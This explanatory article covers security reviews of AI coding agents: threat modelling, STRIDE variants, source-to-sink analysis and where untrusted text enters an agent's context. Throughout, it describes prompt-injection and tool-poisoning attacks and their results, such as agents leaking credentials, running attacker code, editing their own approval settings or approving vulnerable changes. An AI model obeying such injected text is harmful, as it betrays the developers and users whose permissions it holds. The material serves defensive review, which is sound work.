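# Security review of AI coding agents: threat modelling, data-flow analysis and prompt-injection testing

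## What does a security review of a coding agent look for?

A security review of a coding agent looks for ways that text written by strangers could make the agent misuse its permissions. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. Developers use these agents to fix bugs and write features, and many projects on the code-hosting site GitHub run them automatically to sort bug reports or comment on proposed changes. To do this work, an agent has to read text that strangers can write while holding permissions that no stranger should have, such as shell access, write access to the repository, or the access tokens of the account it runs under.

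Attackers do try prompt injection on coding agents, though rarely. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests, which any account can file), pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project was running, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the project's configuration beforehand. The search did not cover instructions in plain sight, so the real number may well be higher.

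### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and enforces its permissions.

The harness assembles a list that contains general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment for shell commands), any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory and, last, the request. Each message in the list has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A server then turns the list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments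 that a language model processes. The context is all the text that the model receives at one step, whoever wrote it.

From this context the model generates either a final answer or a tool call request. In Bolin's example it requests a shell command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the README's text to the context and sends everything back to the model. The model might then request an edit, then another command to check the edit, and so on, perhaps hundreds of times, until it produces a message for the user and the turn ends.

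The README's text stays in the context during later requests in the same conversation, until the history grows too long and the harness replaces the history with a condensed version. In Codex, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to external tools and data, have to enforce their own restrictions.

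### Instructions and data in one context

Suppose an outsider had added an instruction for AI agents to that README. The model would receive it in the same stream of tokens as the user's request and might follow it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The injection is direct when an attacker puts the text into the prompt itself, and indirect when the text is in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an issue, a comment in a source file, or the output of a test.

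Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches documents for a model, anyone who can write to those documents can also prompt the model, without access to the victim's system. They showed that text the user could not see on an open web page changed how Microsoft's Bing chat behaved, and that code-completion tools were also vulnerable. They likened processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The models they tested are long out of date, but Bolin's account of Codex describes the same structure.

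Researchers differ on where to draw the line between direct and indirect prompt injection. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which proposes a defence for software-engineering agents, classes attacker-controlled text in the task description as direct and text in tool outputs as indirect. Nakibly and Babo consider an issue a setting for indirect injection whenever a project's agent reads it. This distinction matters little to a reviewer, since a stranger's words reach the model either way. It matters more to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its vendor's rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the vendor's embarrassment.

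A standard model cannot directly distinguish instructions from quoted text, because a token has the same embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it, in both. As *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out, the model has to infer from the surrounding text which parts to execute as instructions and which to process as data. Developers can help by putting markers around untrusted text, assigning roles, or adding a warning to the prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

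### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison modelled the term "prompt injection" on SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language applications use to query a database. If an application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can type something that the database executes as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command in advance, with blanks for the visitor's values, and pass the values separately. The database never interprets those values as commands, whatever they contain.

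*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the analogy is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure must exist for language models. A database engine handles commands and values by different operations, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking the untrusted parts of its input, makes an injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

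Zverev and colleagues tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. Their method applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that arrives as data, so the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in a document. They fine-tuned several models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters with and without the rotation. On a benchmark of indirect injections in code-related tasks, the rotation lowered the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the injected goal) from 15.3 to 8.8 percent; on another benchmark, the rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent. These were small models answering single prompts, without special safety training, so the results are weak evidence of the rates for a current coding agent. The change of architecture did bring a real improvement, but it still falls far short of the separation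 that a parameterised query achieves.

Coding agents pose a further difficulty that better labelling of data would not remove, because an issue is often legitimately a specification for the agent to implement. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game bot whose owner had a coding agent implement users' feature requests. One request contained hidden text asking for a backdoor that would benefit the requester. The attack needed no technical exploit because the agent followed the feature requests it was given.

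David C therefore recommends comparing prompt injection to the "confused deputy" instead, a privileged component that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model, on this view, is "inherently confusable", so it is sensible to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit by other means what the agent can then do.

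### From source to sink

Much of the vocabulary for such a review comes from the analysis of ordinary programs. A *source* is a place where content an attacker can influence enters the system, such as the README above. A *sink* is an operation where that influence can do harm, such as a shell command, a repository write or a network request. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness with a separate store of permissions for each agent session, describes command execution as the effect attackers most often steer an agent toward when nothing restricts which commands it can run.

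A *guard* is a check, enforced outside the model, that blocks a path from source to sink. For example, a rule in the harness that refuses certain commands is a guard. *AgentBouncer* places its guard at a lower level, on the system calls that programs use to open files or connections. An instruction in the prompt to ignore suspicious text is not a guard, because the model may fail to follow it.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust. Where it lies depends partly on the reviewer's assumptions. *AgentBouncer* trusts the user, the core of the operating system, the installed system tools and the model's provider, and treats everything else as untrusted or only partly trusted. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, however, marks the connection to the model provider as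 a boundary because the user's code leaves the user's own systems there. A company with confidential code might reasonably prefer OWASP's view.

An *outbound channel* is any means by which data can leave the agent's environment, such as a web request, a public comment or a commit. An *exploitable path* is a route from source to sink that an attacker can use under the stated assumptions. The review should state those assumptions explicitly. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), an experimental study of data theft through injected text, the attacker controls only the content of one web page and has no access to the agent's policy, no direct use of its tools and no knowledge of the secret. A path open to that attacker is a far more serious finding than one that requires the right to change the repository.

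A review has to establish four things, which the README example can illustrate:

- What untrusted content enters? Here, the outsider's paragraph, once a maintainer has accepted the change.
- Which tools can it trigger? The shell, at least.
- Which data do those tools reach? Perhaps only the project's files, perhaps also credentials elsewhere on the developer's machine.
- How can data leave? By a web request, if the sandbox permits network access, or in a commit that the agent later publishes.

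*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly separates injection analysis, which covers what can reach the agent, from containment, which covers what the affected process can reach afterwards. It treats containment as the decisive last defence, which fits David C's argument that if nobody can guarantee the model will ignore an injection, the remaining permissions determine how much damage it can do.

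### The lethal trifecta, and harm without a leak

Willison calls the three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it has some way to send information out. An attacker can get an agent that combines all three to fetch private data and send it to them. In 2025, GitHub's MCP server provided all three through a single connection, which could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack, and a reviewer can check for them without knowing anything about the model.

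The trifecta tests only for data theft, but a coding agent can also do damage without disclosing anything. If an injection leads an agent to write a flaw into a repository, everyone who installs the software receives that flaw. When an agent reviews other people's code, the attacker may only want it to approve a change. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulated AI reviewers accepted changes reintroducing known vulnerabilities in 32 of 33 cases.

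The attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census have a similar spread of aims. Nineteen of the 43 sought the agent's secrets, sixteen tried to use its privileges for some other task, and eight tried to forge its verdict on an issue or a change. One account filed eleven of the sixteen on a single day, which inflates that group. Even with those eleven counted as one, 14 of 33 attacks had a goal other than theft, so finding that an agent has no network access is not enough to end a review.

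In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a newsletter that welcomed a broader rule from Meta, Willison conceded the gap. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) roughly keeps the first two properties and widens the third to "change state or communicate externally". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session unless a human or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's example of a coding agent can access and change production systems, so its designers have to filter what it reads by author.

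Willison later objected to this too, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*. He argued that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a sensitive system. Meta's rule already covers the corrupted commit if a public repository that thousands of people install from counts as sensitive, but not if only confidential systems do.

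### How this differs from scanning the agent's code

A security review of a coding agent examines the system that writes the code, whereas the scanners that many organisations already run examine the code itself. The OWASP guide devotes several sections to flaws that these scanners might find or miss, such as packages that do not exist, dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and tests that the agent deleted to make a build pass. All of these can occur without an attacker. An agent could also write a flawless patch and leak an access token while doing so, and no scan of the patch would reveal the leak. The two concerns overlap when a prompt injection causes the agent to write a backdoor. A scanner may catch the backdoor, but an attacker could still use the same path to inject another instruction.

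### Methods of review

Threat modelling produces a structured account of a system's assets, attackers, trust boundaries and possible failures, often using a data-flow diagram and a checklist of threat types such as STRIDE. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan advise development teams to explicitly include coding assistants and their external connections in their threat models.

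Data-flow analysis checks whether the code or configuration contains a route from a given source to a given sink. Taint analysis, its most common form in security work, marks values from untrusted sources and follows them to sinks. It can show that an issue's text reaches a model with shell access, but not whether the model will follow instructions in that text.

Answering that last question requires a controlled test, in which reviewers try an injection against an agent in an isolated environment with a defined success condition. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), for example, the researchers ran each agent in a container with a planted secret and a mock web server, and counted an attack as successful only if the server received a request containing the secret. Results depend heavily on the model. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model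 carried out 19 percent of them.

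## How do reviewers build a threat model of a coding agent?

To build a threat model, reviewers usually set the scope, list the assets and attackers, diagram how data moves, mark the trust boundaries, list the threats wherever data crosses a boundary, and rank those threats. None of this requires running the agent, so a team can begin while the agent is still a design.

### Scope, assets and attackers

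The scope of a threat model depends on what a team does with its language model. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, a post from the consultancy Shostack + Friends, distinguishes teams that train a model, teams that operate one, and teams that call one through a vendor's interface. It also separates four uses of AI: attack, defence, business products and software development. A team with a commercial coding agent typically calls a vendor's model to develop software. It has to consider what each call discloses to the vendor, but it can do little about how the vendor trained the model.

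Shostack + Friends complain that most guidance on AI risk is "literally worth less than the time it takes to read it", often because it doesn't specify which of these situations it covers. Other guides set no priorities, or they include tasks that nobody can complete, such as estimating how likely an attacker is to try something when the reader may know no more about it than the people who wrote the guide.

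Apache Magpie (2026) publishes an unusually specific threat model. Magpie is a collection of tools and instruction files (called skills) that open-source maintainers run inside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, partly to handle confidential reports of security flaws. The threat model excludes the model vendor's infrastructure, defects in the agent harness's own sandbox, and attackers with physical access to the maintainer's computer. The assets to protect include the text of unpublished reports, the identities of the people who sent them, and access tokens for GitHub and email.

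Magpie then describes each attacker by what they can and cannot do. A malicious reporter can write any email but cannot read the private issue tracker. A hostile contributor can read all the public code and look for clues to an unannounced flaw. The list also includes a careless team member, a compromised software dependency and a "steered agent", which is the model after it has read hostile text. The steered agent can produce any command and write any file that the sandbox allows, but it needs the operator's approval or one of Magpie's enforcement tools to act outside the sandbox.

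### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) lists its elements: processes that act on data, stores that hold it, external entities such as users and other companies, the flows between them, and the trust boundaries. In the earlier README example, the harness and the shell are processes, and the repository and any credential files are stores. The user, the outsider and the model's vendor are external entities.

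An agent's tools need particular care. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that each tool creates a data transfer between zones of trust, often one the designers did not expect. For example, a tool for fetching web pages brings data in, but the address it requests can also carry data out. OWASP's diagram for coding agents connects the agent to the developer, the repository's content, the model provider, MCP servers and the automated build jobs that hold an organisation's secrets.

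Magpie's threat model includes two boundary crossings that a reviewer could easily miss. First, some of its tools run outside the sandbox, where they check or carry out the agent's commands. Anything the agent can write, including an ordinary file in the working directory, is potential input to those tools, so Magpie treats it as untrusted. Second, stored text crosses a boundary again whenever an agent reads it. A hostile report may do nothing when one skill imports it, then affect a different skill that reads the stored copy a week later. Magpie therefore treats its tracker's contents as untrusted on every read, even though the tracker is private.

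*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment on how people judge threats. Because data flow diagrams are hard to draw, the researchers chose to give all participants the same finished diagram.

### STRIDE and the ranking of threats

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. In the per-element version, reviewers go through the diagram one element at a time and consider the categories that apply to it. For an external entity, these are spoofing and repudiation. In the per-interaction version, they go through the flows between elements instead. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes an earlier experiment that found no significant difference between the two versions in productivity or precision.

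The examples below come from Magpie's model of its security skills, which import reports, update the tracker and prepare fixes.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Magpie's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A reporter forges an email address to look like a known developer | The agent gives no authority to identity claims in email |
| Tampering | Changing data or behaviour without permission | Text in a report alters how the agent classifies it | The agent marks the text as data and has read-only access to the public code |
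| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove who took it | A team member closes a report, then disputes whether the agent did it | The agent records its actions under its own account |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who should not have it | A message induces the agent to reply with private tracker contents | Replies use fixed templates, and a human writes the first acknowledgement |
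| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of bogus reports exhaust the agent's request limit | Mailing-list moderators handle floods, and Magpie accepts the remaining risk |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions beyond those granted | A report tells the import skill to act as the repair skill and change public code | A written convention keeps skills separate, and access to the public code is read-only |

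The table has no row for prompt injection because injection is a means of attack, and Magpie classifies each injection by its effect. A full table can also make an agent look better protected than it is. The convention in the last row only covers how people write the skills, and according to Magpie, nothing enforces it while the agent runs. A reviewer therefore has to check which of the listed responses are guards that are enforced at runtime.

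Magpie ranks violations by consequence. Stolen credentials, code running outside the sandbox and the publication of confidential reports are critical; an unapproved change to a repository is high; a check that silently fails to run is medium. This ranking avoids the likelihood estimates that Shostack + Friends object to, but it gives a far-fetched theft the same rank as an easy one.

A team can also rank its assets before looking for threats. In eSTRIDE, a variant of STRIDE that Tuma and colleagues describe, the team follows only its most important assets through the diagram. Ordinary STRIDE tends to produce many threats that a team later discards as unimportant.

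### GitHub's threat model of Agentic Workflows

An agentic workflow is an automated repository job that runs a model or an agent. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for building them, runs on its automation service, GitHub Actions. GitHub sets out the threat model in a blog post, *Under the hood* (2026), and a reference page, *Security Architecture*.

Everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain. A prompt-injected agent with a shell could search configuration files and logs for access tokens, then publish them in a comment. Even without tokens, it could flood the maintainers with pointless changes. GitHub therefore assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the permitted ones. In its threat model, GitHub trusts the hardware, the kernel, the container software, three privileged containers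 and the workflow's configuration, and excludes side channels and covert channels.

The design follows from these assumptions. A stranger's issue passes through it as follows:

1. The system checks roles and permissions, then cleans the issue's text. It strips control characters, disables mentions of other users and removes links to unapproved domains. An instruction in ordinary English passes through unchanged.
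2. The agent reads the text in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall restricts its web traffic to approved domains. The credentials for MCP servers sit in a separate gateway, and the token for the model sits in a separate proxy.
3. The agent cannot publish anything directly. It leaves its proposed comments and code changes in a buffer. Once it has exited, fixed rules limit the kind and number of writes (at most three pull requests, for example) and remove unwanted links and secrets.
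4. A second model examines the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the workflow.
5. Separate jobs, each with narrow write permissions, publish whatever remains.

GitHub also describes the limits of each protection. The containers do not help if the firewall or the kernel has a vulnerability. The configuration determines which channels exist, but not what the agent sends through them. The buffer cannot fix a token that someone has given too many permissions. The proxy hides the model's token from the agent's container, but GitHub warns against relying on it to authenticate code already running there.

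In July 2026, the security firm Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack that depended on overly broad permissions. According to Aident's vendor guide, *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. GitHub's threat model had already listed permissive configuration, the weakness GitLost exploited, as a source of violations.

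A reviewer would also have to check the documents against the software. *Under the hood* describes the host's file system as read-only to the agent, with empty layers covering selected paths. *Security Architecture* describes a mode in which the agent can read and write the host's home directory. Home directories often contain credentials, so the reviewer needs to know which description fits the installed version.

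A threat model of one agent may not fit another from the same company. GitHub's Agentic Workflows sends MCP traffic through its gateway, whereas the firewall of GitHub's Copilot coding agent automatically lets that traffic through. In a post about the Copilot agent, GitHub names three main risks: data leaks, prompt injection and uncertainty over who is responsible for an action. For example, if a maintainer assigns the agent to a stranger's issue, it is unclear which of them gave the instruction. GitHub allows only people with write access to assign the agent, and records both the person and the agent on the resulting change.

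### Treating the model as a possible attacker

GitHub's assumption that its own agent may turn hostile has a precedent. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, proposed an approach called Models-As-Threat-Actors. Brauchler argues that, because injected text can steer a model, designers should deny it any asset they would not give to an attacker, especially if it handles untrusted data. Under this approach, a reviewer identifies each model that reads untrusted text and treats everything that model can reach as exposed, without first estimating how well it resists injection.

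Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* extends the method by following trust through the system. Once a model has read untrusted text, its output is untrusted, and so is the output of any model that reads that output. Brauchler's simplest remedy uses two instances of a model. The first takes the user's requests and has the powerful tools, while the second reads untrusted text and has no sensitive tools. Ordinary code combines their answers for the user and shows the first instance only a placeholder for the second's text. If the first instance needs a result from the second, the code passes on only a value that cannot contain an instruction, such as a number or an item from a fixed list.

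This approach suits some coding tasks better than others. A workflow that sorts issues can let an isolated model choose a label from a fixed list. An agent that repairs a bug has to act on a stranger's description of it, and a label can't replace that description. For that agent, the approach still gives a cautious estimate of the possible damage but no clean separation.

Brauchler also says that designers should never use one language model to validate another's output, because an attacker can manipulate both. GitHub's fourth step does this, and the second model reads material that a compromised agent may have written. Fooling the second model does limited damage, since it has no write permissions and the fixed rules still apply. But it would be a weak protection on its own, and a reviewer should not count it as a guard.

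Magpie takes a milder view and calls the model a "semi-trusted executor". It relies more on people, because a maintainer has to confirm every change a skill proposes. Magpie concedes that this protection disappears if maintainers approve changes without reading them.

### STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) reinterprets all six STRIDE categories for AI systems. (An unrelated method from 2021 has the same name.) Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, and repudiation becomes losing the records that would show where an output came from. Information disclosure becomes recovering training data, denial of service becomes exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training.

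These meanings fit a team that trains or operates a model. A reviewer who applied only these meanings to a coding agent could miss ordinary versions of the same threats, such as an unauthorised commit or a stolen access token. The last meaning also blurs the line between prompt injection and jailbreaking, which Willison warned against. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rank threats by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. They acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and have not yet tested whether different analysts agree.

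Their case study was a chatbot, built on the small model Llama-3-8b, that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They identified injection through those emails as a likely threat, then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. The attack success rate was 80 percent, and it fell to 15 percent after they stripped markup from the retrieved text and put markers around it. For injections in retrieved documents alone, the rate fell from 75 to 10 percent.

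The chatbot therefore had a real weakness, which the threat model had identified. The fall from 80 to 15 percent measures the effect of the two repairs. It does not show how well the method finds threats, because nobody modelled the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE, and indirect injection was already a well-known risk for this kind of system. The reviewers also judged only the text of the chatbot's answers, so the results do not show how often an injection would make an agent misuse a tool.

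*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's context or memory, unsafe tool use and interference with the model's reasoning. The new category may remind a reviewer to look for injection, but it describes how an attack happens, while most of the others describe an attack's effect. The reviewer still has to work out whether the injection leads to a leak, a corrupted file or something else.

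ASTRIDE also automates threat modelling. Several vision-language models independently analyse an architecture diagram, and each lists threats, affected components and possible remedies. Another language model then reconciles the lists into a single threat model.

Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 automatically generated records for the image-reading models, setting aside a sixth for testing and training on the rest. They report how far the models' predictions were from the expected answers, both on examples used in training (the training loss) and on held-out examples (the validation loss). The validation loss was consistently higher, by a factor of up to three, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting.

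In one of Bandara and colleagues' before-and-after examples, a model listed only prompt injection for a diagram before training, and added context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards. They do not report precision (the share of listed threats that are correct) or recall (the share of actual threats that the system lists). The evaluation shows that the models learned to attach more labels to diagrams, but the researchers did not check those labels against vulnerabilities in a working system.

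### Evidence on the quality of threat models

Experienced people can model the same system and list quite different threats. Tuma and colleagues gave two teams of automotive professionals the same design, for a mobile app that updates the software in vehicles, and allowed each team six hours after training. The team of three used ordinary STRIDE and found 12 correct threats, while the team of four used eSTRIDE and found 13. Only six threats were on both lists, so each team missed about a third of the 19 they found between them.

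The STRIDE team missed four of the eight high-priority threats that the other team found. Neither team recorded a threat that was plainly wrong, although 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 entries were too vague to judge. With only two teams, each using a different method, we cannot tell how much the method mattered, and Tuma and colleagues suspect that team dynamics played a part. Still, the missed threats are a good reason to have a second group model an important agent independently.

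Knowledge of AI may also help. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), participants used a guided tool to model an AI system. They agreed with the experts about which assets needed protection, but only those with a background in data science found all the relevant threats.

Automated tools have not yet filled this gap. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) compiled a catalogue of threats to a payment protocol for AI agents, then ran STRIDE-GPT, which generates STRIDE threats with a language model, on five versions of the system. None of the tool's 124 entries was new to the catalogue, though the two shared some definitions, which may have increased the overlap. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well models sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better,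 but not consistently or by enough to be reliable, and training on telecommunications or security material did not consistently help. Newer models may do better.

Many such studies treat an expert's list as the correct answer, although experts can miss threats too. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses a stricter standard based on deliberately vulnerable applications, whose flaws are known in advance. STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE were not evaluated this way.

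Magpie's maintainers tested a draft of their threat model on about 40 of the project's past issues, code changes and scanner alerts. They used the draft to decide how the project should handle each one, without knowing the actual outcome. Three statements in the draft would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had fixed. One listed certain development tools as unsupported, which would have excluded a real flaw in one of them. The maintainers narrowed these statements, and two more after a further review, until the model no longer led them to dismiss any of the fixed problems. This tested whether using the model would lead them to wrongly reject a report, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and they repeated the test on the same cases they had used to correct the draft.

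The clearest published example of a threat model leading to working attacks is an audit of a web browser with an AI assistant, not a coding agent. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit, which the AI company Perplexity commissioned before launching its Comet browser. The auditors divided the system into two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and examined how the assistant's tools moved data between them. This revealed a possible route from a hostile web page to the user's logged-in accounts.

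The auditors then built five exploits. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. No comparison team worked without a threat model, so it is hard to say how much the threat model contributed to the discovery. The auditors also could not use it to predict which attempts would succeed. One exploit stopped working after they made a trivial correction to its text.

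## Where can untrusted content enter the agent's context?

The Comet auditors put their hostile text on web pages. A coding agent reads web pages too, along with issues, repository files, tool descriptions, error reports and any plugins its user has installed. Different people control these entry points, so a reviewer has to find out who can write to each one, when the harness loads it, and how much authority the text has once the model receives it.

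*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and classifies attacks by delivery, form and spread. An attack can arrive directly through the user's prompt, indirectly through a repository, documentation or a web page, or through the protocol that connects the agent to its tools. It can be carried in plain text, in the meaning of a piece of code, or in an image or recording. Some attacks end after one interaction, while others persist in the agent's settings or memory, or copy themselves into other repositories.

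They also rank attackers by their level of access. The weakest can only place content in sources such as issues, code comments and web pages. Stronger attackers can also publish tools and skills, and the strongest can intercept network traffic.

The categories are more useful than the totals. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments of their own, and they list 42 attack techniques in their abstract but 31 in their introduction. The categories also overlap. For example, a hostile instruction file arrives through the repository and may persist by changing the agent's settings.

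### Who can write to each entry point

The loading times and levels of authority below are typical. A reviewer has to check them against the particular harness.

| Who can write it | Entry point | When the harness loads it | Authority it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a public project, any account | Issues, pull requests and comments | When a new item starts a workflow, or when the agent fetches it | Material to work on, or a specification if someone assigns the issue to the agent |
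| Anyone who can cause or submit an error | Error reports and logs | When the agent investigates a fault | Evidence about the fault, sometimes with suggested repairs |
| The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Web pages | When the agent searches or opens a page | Reference material |
| Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Source files and documentation | When the agent opens the file | Material to work on |
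| Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | Usually at the start of a session | Guidance from the project |
| The tool's publisher | Tool descriptions | Before the first tool call | Directions for using the tool |
| The tool's operator and whoever wrote the data it returns | Tool results | After each call | Data, at least in principle |
| The maintainers, and anyone who takes over their repository | Plugins and skills | At installation and in later sessions | Instructions, often with code that runs under the user's account |

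Which content is untrusted depends on whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo point out that maintainers' agents read issues, which anyone can write, while visitors' agents read the README, which the maintainers write. They found attacks through both issues and READMEs. In one project, the lead developer had added hidden README text that told language models to buy a particular token. A developer who asks an agent to integrate someone else's library should therefore treat the library's documentation as untrusted, even though its maintainers would reasonably trust it.

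Hostile text can also stay online for a long time. On 10 November 2026, Nakibly and Babo checked the 43 attacks they had found in issues and pull requests, the oldest of which was more than a year old. Thirty-four were still online with the hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack; the other seven deletions were issues that one attacker had filed in their own repositories. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read it.

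### Why authority matters as much as origin

The role the harness gives a message affects how much weight the model puts on it. Maloyan and Namiot describe an instruction hierarchy that developers train models to follow, in which tool output and other external content rank below the user's instructions.

A sentence telling agents to run a setup script before they start work is ordinary project guidance in an AGENTS.md file, which holds standing instructions for coding agents. In Bolin's account of Codex, the harness collects these files before the first request and sends their contents in the user's role, so the model should follow the sentence much as if the user had typed it. If the same sentence is in an issue comment, it reaches the model as tool output, and a well-trained model should treat it only as a record of what somebody wrote.

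Training a model to respect the hierarchy therefore gives little protection against a hostile instruction file. It might even make the model follow the file more reliably.

Changing a project's AGENTS.md is harder than posting a comment, which partly offsets the greater authority that agents give the file. But a pull request can include a new version of AGENTS.md, and a harness that loads it before a maintainer has accepted it treats a stranger's words as project guidance. Developers also open unfamiliar repositories in their agents. AIShellJack, a framework for testing coding editors, relies on this and places its injections in files that the editor treats as trusted configuration.

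Untrusted text can also gain authority after it enters the context. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2025. Text in an issue or a code comment could lead the agent to edit a settings file in the developer's workspace. The harness then stopped asking the user to approve the agent's actions. Because the harness enforces its settings regardless of what the model reads, this edit gave an attacker more power than a high-ranking prompt would have. An inventory of entry points should therefore include every file that the agent can write and the harness later loads.

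### How trusted tools deliver untrusted content

When users connect an agent to a well-known service, they decide to trust the company that runs it, but they usually know nothing about the people whose text the service stores and passes on. Pluto Security describes an example involving Apify, a service that collects data from websites. Text from a web page, returned through Apify's official MCP connector, triggered a second action under the user's Apify account, which the user had not requested. The connector was genuine, but the page's author controlled part of what it returned.

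The publisher of a tool can also be the attacker. Microsoft (2025) defines tool poisoning as putting hostile instructions in the description of an MCP tool, which the model reads when deciding what to call but the user doesn't see. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool for fetching user data. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the tool's description told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents with its request. The description is already in the context when the session begins, so the attacker doesn't need to plant instructions in an issue or web page.

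Checking a tool's description once may not be enough, because the operator of a hosted MCP server can change it after the user has approved the tool. Researchers call this a "rug pull". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* describes a Microsoft example in which a finance agent uses a third-party tool to look up extra invoice information. The tool's visible name and summary stay the same, but its description changes, and the agent begins attaching unpaid-invoice data to its requests. The task may still appear to the user to have finished normally.

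In June 2026, Tenet Security disclosed an attack it calls "agentjacking", which reaches the agent through an error report. Sentry, a service that collects errors from running applications, gives developers a key for submitting reports, and websites openly include this key in the code they send to visitors. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) showed that an outsider could use the key to submit a fake error containing instructions. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent read the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Tenet Security found 2,388 exposed organisations and observed more than 100 agents acting on injected text.

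The figure of 2,388 counts organisations that an attacker could have reached, not successful attacks. Tenet specialises in securing AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The design flaw, according to the researchers' statement quoted in The Hacker News (2026), is that Sentry accepts reports from anyone with the key and its MCP server then returns them to agents as "trusted system output". According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore such text. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause.

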